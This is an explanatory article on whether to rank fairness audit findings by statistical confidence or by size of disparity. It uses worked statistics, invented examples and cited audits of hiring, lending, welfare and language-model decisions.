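# Ranking fairness audit findings by statistical confidence or by size of disparity

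## What does a fairness audit report, and why must its findings be put in order?

A fairness audit checks whether a decision system treats groups of people differently. The system might be a model that screens job applicants, scores patients for risk or recommends loans. The auditor might be the company that runs the system, an outside firm, a regulator or a team of journalists. The auditor sorts the people the system assessed into groups by sex, race, age or some other attribute, then computes a rate for each group and compares the rates. Each comparison is a finding, which consists of a group, a reference group, an outcome and the gap between the two groups on that outcome, usually in percentage points.

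A broad audit returns more findings than anyone has time to investigate, so someone has to decide which come first. The two obvious ways are to rank findings by how sure the auditor is that a gap exists or by how large the gap is, and these can produce opposite orders.

### What an audit compares

The simplest outcome is the selection rate, the share of a group that the system approves, shortlists or flags. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and relies heavily on this rate. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an auditor under that law must calculate selection rates and impact ratios (one group's rate divided by another's) by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Selection rates are also practical because an auditor can compute them without knowing what the right decision would have been, as *What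 we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out.

Error rates require knowing who truly meets the criterion. The true positive rate is the share selected among people who meet it, and the false positive rate is the share selected among people who do not. Amsterdam built a welfare model to pick out applications that warranted investigation, so being selected was a burden. Lighthouse Reports published the first version's results by group in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58% of Dutch ones, a gap of 18.5 points in selection rate. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, it flagged 43.88% of non-Dutch applicants and 25.86% of Dutch ones, a gap of 18 points in false positive rate. These figures imply true positive rates of about 59% for non-Dutch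 applicants and 44% for Dutch ones. A fourth finding for the same two groups points the other way, because a flagged Dutch applicant was more likely to be a false alarm than a flagged non-Dutch one, 39.6% against 33.3%.

### Why the list gets so long

Most of the findings in an audit can come from intersections of groups. Suppose an auditor records two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands. Counting each category alone and every combination across two or three attributes, there are 89 groups. If the auditor compares each group with a reference on selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, the audit has 267 findings.

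Real audits easily reach this scale. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, examined 58 groups, formed from race, gender and age, in one audit of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They remark that with many groups and several metrics, discovering some disparity is "hardly surprising", and that the useful task is to locate the severe ones. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on 16 synthetic disease-prediction tasks and 15 patient attributes, which makes 240 pairings before any intersections. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that New York's rules permit auditors to leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. This is a crude way to shorten the list, because it excludes the smallest groups however large their disparities are.

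In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents personas that differed by race, gender identity or political ideology and had them make everyday choices, such as whether to fill in the census online. From 804 pairings of an activity with one of those attributes, they collected 506 scenarios with a statistically significant disparity. They were looking for disparities and rewrote scenarios that didn't show one, so the 506 cannot be used to estimate how common bias is. But 506 cases are a lot to investigate, and the researchers say that finding them does not settle which most deserve investigation. Asking people did not produce a consensus either. When different participants judged the same pair of cases, they chose the same one 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

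Deployed systems have the same problem. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona's public job-placement service using about 497,000 records, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Overall the service looked even-handed, since women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. Breaking down the data revealed many gaps. For mid-salary jobs, the service shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men. For full-time jobs, the figures were 9.00% and 11.87%. Women's profiles went to lower-paying vacancies than men's in 15 of 20 sectors. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted 3.51% of the time, compared with 11.89% for men, but only 285 records were for non-binary candidates.

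Galdón-Clavell reported these findings in order of robustness, with the large samples first, and marked the non-binary result as indicative only. This order is defensible, but it means readers see a gap of 2 points well before a gap of more than 8.

### What an investigation costs and what it can uncover

A finding shows that two rates differ, but not why. In Barcelona the gaps could have come from the mix of candidates, the search platform's filters or the judgement of the staff who drew up shortlists, and Galdón-Clavell could not separate these with the data available. Finding the cause requires further investigation, which is slow.

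New York's financial regulator began investigating Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the Apple Card, in November 2019, after complaints on Twitter that the bank gave women lower credit limits. The regulator announced sixteen months later, on March 23, 2021, that it had found no violation, according to Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021). Banking Dive reported that the regulator had gone through thousands of pages of records, interviewed applicants and witnesses, and analysed underwriting data for roughly 400,000 New Yorkers.

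Other investigations do find a mechanism. In the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the student lender Earnest, the state alleged that the lending model had hurt Black and Hispanic applicants by using the Cohort Default Rate, the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The state also objected to a rule that automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card. Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million, in a settlement that ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) dates to July 10, 2025. A lender can remove an input or a rule, but a table of approval rates alone would not have identified either one.

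In Amsterdam, Lighthouse Reports spent eight months testing one model. The city had adjusted the model's training data until the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants nearly closed. In a live pilot the bias reversed, with Dutch applicants and women more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the city dropped the project. The city said it spent about €500,000 on the whole project, including building the model, plus €35,000 on the consultants Deloitte, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). None of these cases shows what it costs to follow up a single finding, and a company's own staff, who already have the data, may well work faster. But if each investigation takes anything like this much effort, a team will complete only a handful a year from a list of hundreds of findings.

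### The statistics behind a finding

An audit sees a limited number of decisions, so the gap it measures is an estimate of a true gap: the one that would appear if the system went on judging similar people for ever. The standard error is the typical amount by which the estimate misses the true gap because the sample is finite. For two groups with selection rates p1 and p2 and sizes n1 and n2, it is

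standard error = sqrt( p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2 )

Group size sits in the denominator under a square root, so four times as many people halve the standard error. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the test statistic:

z = (p1 − p2) / sqrt( p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2 )

A z of 3 means that the gap is three times its typical sampling error. The p-value expresses this as the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the true gap were zero. By convention, many auditors call a finding statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which corresponds to z above 1.96. At that threshold, about 13 of the 267 comparisons above would be significant even if the system had no true gaps.

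A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimated gap to 1.96 above it. Over repeated samples, intervals built this way contain the true gap 95% of the time. For a reader who wants only one of these quantities, the interval is the most informative because it shows both the size of the gap and its uncertainty in the same units.

A test can also miss a true gap. Power is the probability that a test detects a true gap of a given size, and the minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap it would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. A gap counts as detected when its estimate exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Estimates vary around the true gap, so for 80% of them to exceed that threshold, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors above it. The minimum detectable gap is therefore about 2.8 standard errors.

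Turned around, the same reasoning gives the number of people an audit needs. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, set out the formula. When the aim is to detect any gap above zero, and w is the share of the sample that comes from the first group, it reads

total sample = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p1(1 − p1)/w + p2(1 − p2)/(1 − w) ] / gap²

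Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Singh and colleagues calculated sample sizes for a model that predicts whether Americans earn more than $50,000. The model gave a positive prediction to 34.8% of Black or African American people and 44.0% of white people, and detecting a gap of that size takes about 855 people across both groups. The gap in true positive rate was slightly larger, at 11 points, but detecting it takes 1,379 people, because only those who actually earn more than $50,000 count toward that rate. For another metric, the gap was 0.3 points and the required sample was 846,671 people.

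An audit that ignores statistical power can give false reassurance. Roy and colleagues measured an average gap of 11.3 points in error rates between patient age groups, but the gap was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. The minimum detectable gap was 32.9 points. The lack of significant findings may only mean that the smallest age group had too few patients for the test to detect disparities.

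### Four findings in two orders

Four invented findings, A to D, show how the orderings differ. Each compares a group's approval rate with that of a reference group of the same size, which is always 50%.

| Finding | People per group | Approved | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | z | p-value | 95% interval (points) | Minimum detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 49.5% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.0000006 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 |
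| B | 2,000 | 44% | 6 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.0001 | 2.9 to 9.1 | 4.4 |
| C | 100 | 35% | 15 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 0.03 | 1.5 to 28.5 | 19 |
| D | 20 | 25% | 25 | 14.8 | 1.7 | 0.09 | −4 to 54 | 41 |

For B, the reference group contributes 0.50 × 0.50 / 2,000 = 0.000125 to the variance of the gap, and the other group contributes 0.44 × 0.56 / 2,000 = 0.0001232. The sum is 0.0002482, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.01575, or about 1.6 points. The gap of 0.06 is therefore 0.06 / 0.01575 = 3.8 standard errors.

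The confidence ordering lists findings from the largest z down, which gives A, B, C, D. The size ordering lists them from the largest gap down, which gives the reverse, D, C, B, A. From A to D the gap grows 50-fold, but the standard error grows nearly 150-fold because the groups are smaller, so z falls by two thirds. The two orderings need not be exact opposites in a real audit. For example, a large group with a large gap would rank near the top of both.

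C is significant even though its gap is smaller than its minimum detectable gap. If the true gap is 15 points, an audit with 100 people per group detects it only about 58% of the time, so C's result took a little luck. Detecting that gap 80% of the time would take about 167 people per group. D has 20 people per group and would need about 55 to detect its own gap at the same rate.

D's figures are less reliable than the others. The formula for z assumes that the estimated gap follows a normal distribution, which is only roughly true when comparing 5 approvals out of 20 with 10 out of 20. Fisher's exact test, which uses the possible ways of distributing 15 approvals among 40 people, gives a p-value of about 0.19, twice the figure in the table. D ranks last by confidence under either test. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes another problem with z in very small groups, where a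 rate near zero or one makes the estimated variance collapse and a few people can produce a very large z. Some groups are too small for any test to help. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) observes that a handful of people may not provide conclusive evidence, however large the gap.

The confidence ordering ranks findings by the strength of the evidence that a gap is real, meaning that it is more than an accident of who was in the sample. A real gap in this sense need not be discrimination, since job applicants may differ in qualifications that the auditor never saw. The size ordering helps show whether a gap matters, but size is only part of that judgment, because a one-point difference in mortgage approvals and a one-point difference in advertising clicks do not matter equally. Some rules combine the two orderings, and American discrimination law has its own standards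 for which of them counts, but neither ordering can replace the other. A's gap is almost certainly real, but at half a point it may not justify a month of anyone's work. D's gap would be serious if it were real, but the data are consistent both with the system treating the group no worse than the reference group and with it almost never approving the group's members.

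## Why do very small gaps rise to the top when findings are ordered by statistical confidence?

Of the four invented findings, A came first by confidence with a gap of only half a point, because each of its groups had 500,000 people. For two groups of n people each, the test statistic can be written with the sample size pulled out:

z = gap × √n / √( p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2) )

When an auditor collects more data from the same system, only √n grows. For approval rates of 49.5% and 50%, the denominator is 0.707, so z is about 0.00707 × √n. The table shows this half-point gap at four sample sizes.

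| People per group | Standard error (points) | z | p-value | 95% interval (points) | Chance that p falls below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.24 | 0.2 | 0.82 | −3.9 to 4.9 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.7 | 0.48 | −0.9 to 1.9 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.03 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 61% |
| 500,000 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.0000006 | 0.3 to 0.7 | over 99% |

The middle columns assume that the estimated gap equals the true gap. In practice, z would vary by about 1 in either direction from sample to sample, which the last column takes into account. An auditor with 1,000 people per group would almost certainly miss the gap, while one with 500,000 per group would almost certainly find it, even though the system behaves the same way in both cases.

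Any true gap other than zero will reach a high z if the groups are large enough. A gap a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many people to reach the same z, so a gap of 0.05 points would reach a z of 5 at 50 million people per group. A city's job service will never see that many people, but a large advertising platform does.

Statisticians call this the large-sample problem with p-values. In *Too Big to Fail*, Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013) surveyed information systems research, where samples often exceed 10,000 observations. They found that many papers supported their hypotheses using only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient. Sorting an audit table by p-value can likewise lead readers to overlook the size of each gap.

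Some auditors use the p-value itself to measure bias. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked most of the models they tested at least about 180,000 hiring questions and defined a model's bias as one minus the p-value, averaged over pairs of genders. On that scale, the half-point gap in the table would score 0.18 with 1,000 people per group, 0.52 with 10,000 and 0.97 with 100,000. A perfectly fair model would average about 0.5, because its p-values would spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. The score can still compare two prompts tested on the same number of questions, which is mainly how the paper used it. But a team that asked the same model ten times as many questions would probably report more bias.

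### Why a stricter threshold does not help

Requiring stronger evidence does not exclude trivial gaps when the groups are large enough. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.00019 for an audit with 267 findings. The half-point gap still reaches any required z once each group has about 20,000 × z² people.

| Threshold for p | z required | People per group at which a half-point gap reaches it |
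|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 77,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.58 | 133,000 |
| 0.00019 (0.05 divided among 267 tests) | 3.74 | 279,000 |
| 0.00000005 (0.05 divided among a million tests) | 5.45 | 594,000 |

Making the threshold a million times stricter raises the required sample size less than eightfold, because the tails of the normal distribution thin out so fast that a modest increase in z makes p far smaller.

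Corrections for multiple testing also don't change the order of the findings. Bonferroni applies one threshold to the whole list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, uses the same ranked p-values. Both remove findings from the bottom of the list, where the small groups are. At the threshold for 267 tests, C drops out despite its gap of 15 points, while A stays at the top with a gap of half a point.

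Another proposal is to tighten the threshold as the sample grows. The econometrician Aris Spanos argues that this eases the problem without addressing it, and recommends calculating after the test how large a discrepancy the data warrant. For A, if the true gap were only 0.3 points, an estimate of 0.5 or more would occur about 2% of the time, so the data are good evidence that the gap exceeds 0.3 points but no evidence that it exceeds one point.

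To keep A off the list permanently, the required z would have to grow as fast as √n, which amounts to setting a minimum gap. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets such a minimum explicitly by testing against a declared tolerance. It notes that many fairness tests use exactly zero disparity as their benchmark, although an auditor often wants to know whether a disparity is unacceptable.

### Fourteen language models and one hiring question

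Auditors of language models usually write the test cases themselves, so the sample size depends on how many queries they will pay for. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and decide yes or no on a phone screen for each candidate. They used about 6,000 real US job postings and pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for the name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs with one Black-sounding and one White-sounding name, and thirteen also judged 48,048 pairs with one male and one female name.

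The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes for White-sounding names 2.12 points more often. Every later model showed either no significant racial gap or one that favoured Black-sounding names. The table shows selected results, with z calculated from the width of each interval.

| Model and comparison | Favoured group | Gap (points) | 95% interval (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, race | White | 2.12 | 1.82 to 2.43 | 13.6 |
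| Llama-3.1-8B, race | Black | 3.01 | 2.51 to 3.50 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B, race | Black | 0.67 | 0.47 to 0.87 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, race | Black | 1.04 | 0.66 to 1.42 | 5.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, gender | Women | 0.41 | 0.23 to 0.59 | 4.5 |
| Grok-4.1-fast, race | Black | 0.40 | 0.07 to 0.75 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, gender | Women | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.34 | 2.3 |

Gemma's gender gap of 0.18 points comes from 87 more yeses for women than for men across 48,048 pairs. It is significant at the usual threshold, with a p-value of 0.023, but not after a Bonferroni correction. Grok's racial gap of 0.40 points also loses significance after the correction, while Claude Haiku's gender gap of 0.41 points remains significant. These two gaps are nearly the same size, but the gender comparison had twice as many pairs. If Gemma's gap stayed the same, doubling the number of postings would raise its z-score to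 about 3.2, enough to remain significant after the correction.

Findings rank higher by confidence when the sample is larger, but also when the model more often gives the same answer to both members of a pair. Gemma's racial gap ranks above DeepSeek's, though it is about a third smaller and both models judged the same number of pairs. In a paired test, pairs that get the same answer cancel out, and only pairs that get different answers add noise. Gemma gave different answers in 547 pairs, compared with 2,219 for DeepSeek.

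### When the null hypothesis is slightly wrong

So far the gaps have been real, if tiny. Large samples can also produce overwhelming evidence of unfairness in a system that has none. The null hypothesis, the assumption under test, is usually that a fair system would produce a gap of exactly zero. If the comparison itself is a little off, a fair system produces some other figure, and then

z ≈ (gap due to unfairness + fixed error) × √n / √( p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2) )

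More data shrinks the sampling noise but not the fixed error. If there is no unfairness and the fixed error is half a point, the first table in this section applies unchanged. In an audit of real applicants, the error might come from a difference in experience that the auditor didn't record.

Experiments with invented applicants avoid that problem but have others. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five language models about hiring, lending and medical triage, varying the applicants' names. When a model ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.18. This was about twice the largest demographic effect on the same outcome, although the data could not establish that the two effects differed. An audit that listed one group first more often would find a gap that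 the names did not cause. A side experiment on wording had a similar flaw. The two groups of names had been attached to different applications, and adjusting for this reduced the raw racial gap from 0.32 rating points to 0.01.

Randomness in a model's answers is another reason zero can be the wrong baseline. A common test changes the patient's or applicant's identity and counts how often the decision flips, but many models sometimes change their answer even when the prompt is identical. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) therefore compares the flip rate with how often the model changes its answer when the same prompt is repeated, because a flip rate below that level cannot be attributed to demographics.

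In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) measured how this kind of error grows with sample size. They simulated cities where the decision system was fair by construction, so every finding of unfairness was a false alarm. In each city, a protected group was concentrated in certain areas. Bad outcomes also clustered in certain areas, for reasons unrelated to merit or to the group, as they might where the local labour market is weak. The two patterns overlapped somewhat by chance in any one city.

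The audit compared pairs of residents with similar merit and scored how often the resident from the area with more of the protected group got the worse outcome. It counted a city as unfair if a fair system would score that high at most 5% of the time. Calculating this requires a model of a fair system. The audit was run with four models: one in which outcomes depend on merit alone, two that also let outcomes vary smoothly across the map, and the true model, which no real auditor would have. The table shows the share of fair cities flagged as unfair under each model, based on 500 cities per setting.

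| Model of a fair system | 400 people | 800 people | 1,600 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit alone | 11.0% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Merit and coarse local variation | 6.2% | 10.4% | 17.4% |
| Merit and finer local variation | 5.0% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| True model | 4.4% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

With the true model, the false alarm rate stayed near the intended 5%. With the merit-only model, it nearly doubled when the sample quadrupled. Even the finer map, which looked adequate at 400 people, had twice the intended rate at 1,600, which is still a small audit. The researchers built the clustering as a stress test, so the percentages do not carry over to real cities, but false alarms from an imperfect model do still increase with sample size.

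A still more flexible map would prevent most of the false alarms, but the audit would also miss more unfair cities. Across five increasing levels of detail at 800 people, the false alarm rate fell from 10.4% to 0.6%, while the share of truly unfair cities that the audit caught fell from 55.0% to 11.0%. A map flexible enough to absorb every harmless local pattern also absorbs discrimination that follows neighbourhood lines. Jafta and coauthors conclude that someone must declare how much local variation is legitimate before looking at the outcomes, because no one can determine this from the data.

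### Thresholds borrowed from another population

Jafta and colleagues also tested a single threshold that a regulator could publish for every city. They set it so that 5% of fair cities without local clustering would exceed it, then applied it to fair cities with clustering. It flagged 21.0% of them when the audit had perfect information about merit and about where the protected group lived, and 9.2% when the audit had to estimate both. Recalibrating the threshold for each city lowered these rates to 6.2% and 3.4%. In the realistic version, where the audit had to estimate, recalibration also lowered the share of unfair cities caught from 27.4% to 22.4%.

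Larger samples reduced the borrowed threshold's false alarms only a little. With perfect information, it flagged 25.0% of fair cities with samples of 400 people and 17.8% with samples of 1,600. A fair system's score depends on how the protected group's neighbourhoods happen to overlap with the clusters of bad outcomes, and surveying more residents does not change that overlap.

The researchers picked two cities to illustrate how raw scores can mislead. The fair city scored 0.0468, above the borrowed threshold of 0.0441, but a fair system there would average 0.0455. The unfair city scored 0.0405 and would have passed, although a fair system there would exceed 0.0396 only 5% of the time. Ranking by raw score wrongly puts the fair city first. Ranking by p-values calculated against each city's own benchmark correctly puts the unfair city first, with a p-value of 0.018 compared with 0.31 for the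 fair city.

### How good is the case for ordering by confidence?

The best argument for ordering findings by confidence is that it keeps investigators from pursuing gaps that arose by chance. If an audit had no true gaps, there would be at most a 5% chance of any finding passing the Bonferroni threshold. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 demographic comparisons, and none remained significant after correction. One of them, a rating advantage of 0.047 on a five-point scale with an interval of 0.002 to 0.092, would have counted as a finding if they had tested it alone.

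That argument supports a minimum standard of evidence better than it supports a ranking. The p-values of A and B are both small enough to dismiss chance for practical purposes, so the difference between them is no reason to investigate a half-point gap before a six-point one. Near the top of a long list, ordering by confidence mostly separates findings that are already certain enough. Investigations can also be wasted on gaps that are real but trivial or that have a legitimate cause, and a high z doesn't rule out either.

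Another advantage of ordering by confidence is that an auditor can state an error rate. An auditor who uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% can tell a regulator that, on average, no more than 5% of the reported findings should be false. An auditor who lists the largest gaps has no such figure. But the figure is reliable only if the null hypothesis is suitable, and in the simulated cities the actual rate was 21.4% when the nominal rate was 5%. The procedure also counts a finding as false only when the true gap is exactly zero. In a large system hardly any gap may be exactly zero, which would make the guarantee easy to meet and of little use.

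It is harder to judge the claim that a small, precisely measured gap may point to a systematic cause. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually good evidence, from about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers. Pymetrics' algorithms recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, so the gap would not have been flagged under a rule based on US guidelines, which treat a disparity as substantial when the ratio is below 0.8. But this modest overall gap concealed severe gaps in individual positions, 10.6% of which had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants that was still statistically significant after correction.

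The most certain gap does not necessarily conceal the worst problems. The z values below are approximate. Each applicant who reported a race counts once, and the calculation treats applicants as independent.

| Group | Recommended | Gap from White applicants (points) | Approximate z | Positions with adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.0 | 51 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 5.8 | 36 | 10.6% |
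| Hispanic | 56.8% | 1.5 | 9 | 0.8% |

Ordering by confidence puts Asian applicants first because there were nearly five times as many of them as Black applicants, even though the share of positions with adverse impact was twice as high for Black applicants. The gap for Hispanic applicants is also statistically clear, at about nine standard errors, although almost no positions had adverse impact against them.

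An overall gap can also be small because larger gaps within it cancel out. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5 scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Black candidates scored on average 0.074 points below White candidates, a difference that was not significant at the 0.05 level even with a sample that large. But compared with White men, Black men scored 0.303 points lower and Black women 0.379 points higher, both with p-values under 0.001. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to advance than White men with similar résumés. The same researchers extended the test to five models in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) and reported lower scores for Black men in most of them.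 A pattern shared across developers is better evidence of a systematic cause than a high z-score in one model. An auditor who finds a small but statistically significant gap should break it down by position and by combinations of attributes before spending months investigating the average.

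## Why do small groups rise to the top when findings are ordered by size of gap?

Breaking an overall gap down by position or by combinations of attributes divides the same people into smaller groups, and small groups give noisier estimates. When both groups in a comparison have n people and a true rate of 50%, the standard error of the gap is

standard error = √(0.5 / n)

If two groups both have a true rate of 50%, the standard error of the estimated gap between them is 15.8 points with 20 people per group and 1.6 points with 2,000. Estimated gaps for small groups can therefore be much further from the true gap, in either direction, than those for large groups. An auditor who sorts by estimated gap will find small groups at both ends of the list, some apparently treated worst and others apparently treated best.

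Suppose an audit makes 20 independent comparisons, each between two groups of 20 people, and everyone has a 50% chance of approval, so there are no true gaps. Each measured gap has a standard deviation of 15.8 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the largest apparent shortfall averages 1.87 × 15.8 = 29.5 points. The table shows how this figure changes with group size and the number of comparisons.

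| People per group | Standard error (points) | Average largest shortfall, 20 comparisons (points) | Average largest shortfall, 267 comparisons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.8 | 29.5 | 45 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 13.2 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 500,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Finding D's gap of 25 points, with 20 people per group, is smaller than the gap that chance alone would typically put at the top of such a list. If ten of the 20 comparisons had 2,000 people per group, a small group would still come first more than 99% of the time. Real comparisons are rarely independent, because they often share a reference group. If that group is very large, only the small group's noise matters, and the largest of 20 shortfalls averages about 21 points.

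### Why the top gap overstates the true one

A finding can reach the top because its true gap is large or because its sampling error is large, and in small groups sampling error usually accounts for more of the measured gap.

Suppose the 20 true gaps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 20 people per group, the true gaps contribute 25 to the variance of the estimates and noise contributes 250, so on average 25/275, or 9%, of an estimated gap is real. The top estimate averages 31 points, but the true gap behind it averages about 3. With 2,000 people per group, the top estimate averages 9.8 points and the true gap 8.9. Shrinkage methods use the same proportion to pull noisy estimates towards a common value.

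Filtering out findings that are not statistically significant removes many false alarms, but the small-group gaps that remain are still exaggerated. With 100 people per group, an estimated gap must reach about 14 points to be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, any significant estimate in the right direction is at least 2.8 times the true gap.

### Metrics that report the largest difference

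Some audits summarise an attribute by the largest difference between any two of its groups, which is how *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) defines unfairness. The definition works for true rates, but an auditor has only estimates, and picking the highest and lowest of them tends to select one that is too high by chance and one that is too low.

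Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, gave an early account of the problem. They simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups and tested six summary metrics, including the largest difference. All six exaggerated the true differences on average, and the exaggeration grew as the number of groups rose and each group got smaller.

Suppose a model is correct for 80% of the people in every group, so there are no true gaps in accuracy. If an auditor splits 5,000 people into 5 groups of 1,000, the largest measured accuracy gap between any two groups averages about 3 percentage points. With 100 groups of 50, it averages about 28 points. An auditor who ranked attributes by this gap would put language, with 100 groups, far above age, with 5, even though the model is equally accurate for every group.

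Putting a confidence interval around such a metric may not help. Lum and colleagues computed 95% intervals for the variance of performance across 100 groups by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the data. When the groups truly differed, the intervals contained the true variance only 10% to 15% of the time, because the resampling started from estimates that were already too spread out. Subtracting the noise added by both the original sampling and the resampling raised this to between 93% and 95%. They also examined a model of census incomes, where the smallest of eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals indicated that true positive rates differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

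### How often a sample points to the wrong group

Noise can also reverse the direction of a gap. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of a model that predicts whether people released on parole in Georgia will reoffend. With the full audit data of about 7,750 people, the gap in predicted reoffending was −0.07, to the disadvantage of Black parolees. The gap had the opposite sign in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and in 25% of samples of 500. An auditor with one of those samples would conclude that the model disadvantaged White parolees.

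These percentages probably overstate the effect of sample size alone. The standard error formula predicts a wrong sign in about 1% of samples of 1,000 and 5% of samples of 500. The simulation retrained the model on 100 random splits of the data and bootstrapped each sample, and both steps add variation. But even a sample of 500 had about 200 people in the smaller racial group, and with only 20 people per group and rates near 50%, a true gap of 7 points would have the wrong sign in roughly 30% of samples.

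### How small is too small?

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* proposes a test that depends on group size. It compares a group's approval rate with everyone else's, using the counts of approvals and refusals inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses a Wald test, the ordinary z-based test. Otherwise the auditor uses a Bayesian estimate, which starts by treating every combination of the four underlying proportions as equally likely and updates that assumption with the observed counts. The auditor then draws many plausible sets of proportions from the result, calculates the gap in approval rates for each set, and flags the group if the interval containing the middle 95% of those gaps excludes zero.

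The researchers trained a model to predict which people in a census dataset earn more than $50,000. The table compares the two intervals for four groups.

| Group | People | Wald interval (points) | Bayesian interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" race, under 18, female | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander, over 65, male | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White, over 65, female | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
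| Black | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The model did not predict a high income for either of the two girls. Because their rate is zero, their estimated variance is also zero, and z reaches about 65. The group would therefore rank near the top whether findings were ordered by confidence or by size. Bootstrapping gives the same narrow interval, because every resample contains only negative predictions. The Bayesian interval is wide enough to show that two people provide almost no information. With larger groups, the bootstrap and Bayesian intervals agree.

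The exact cutoff makes little difference. Over 20 random splits of the census data, the procedure flagged 1,097 violations with a cutoff of either 30 or 1,000, and 1,159 with a cutoff of 1.

The paper also compares the new procedure with a fixed rule that flags any gap above 10 points. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the fixed rule flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while the new procedure consistently found too little evidence. For one large group in the census data, the fixed rule missed a statistically significant gap. The researchers consider this a failure of the rule, but a gap below 10 points in a large group might be too small to justify an investigation.

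The paper defines the resolution limit as the group size below which no gap can be significant. If a system refuses half of all applicants, it must refuse at least 9 members of a group of 10 before the test flags the group. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, and the system must refuse every one of them. A fair system would refuse all 35 about 2.5% of the time, since 0.9³⁵ ≈ 0.025. Such a system could therefore refuse every member of a group of 30 without the test flagging it. Ordering by size would not rank this case high either, because the gap is only 10 points.

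### What a non-significant result means

A non-significant result for a small group is weak evidence of fairness. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* measured how weak this evidence is, using simulated groups with a true positive rate of 70%, compared with 85% for the reference group. The table shows how often the test detected the 15-point gap.

| People in the group who meet the criterion | Share of unfair groups detected |
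|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 30 | 52% |
| 120 | 95% |

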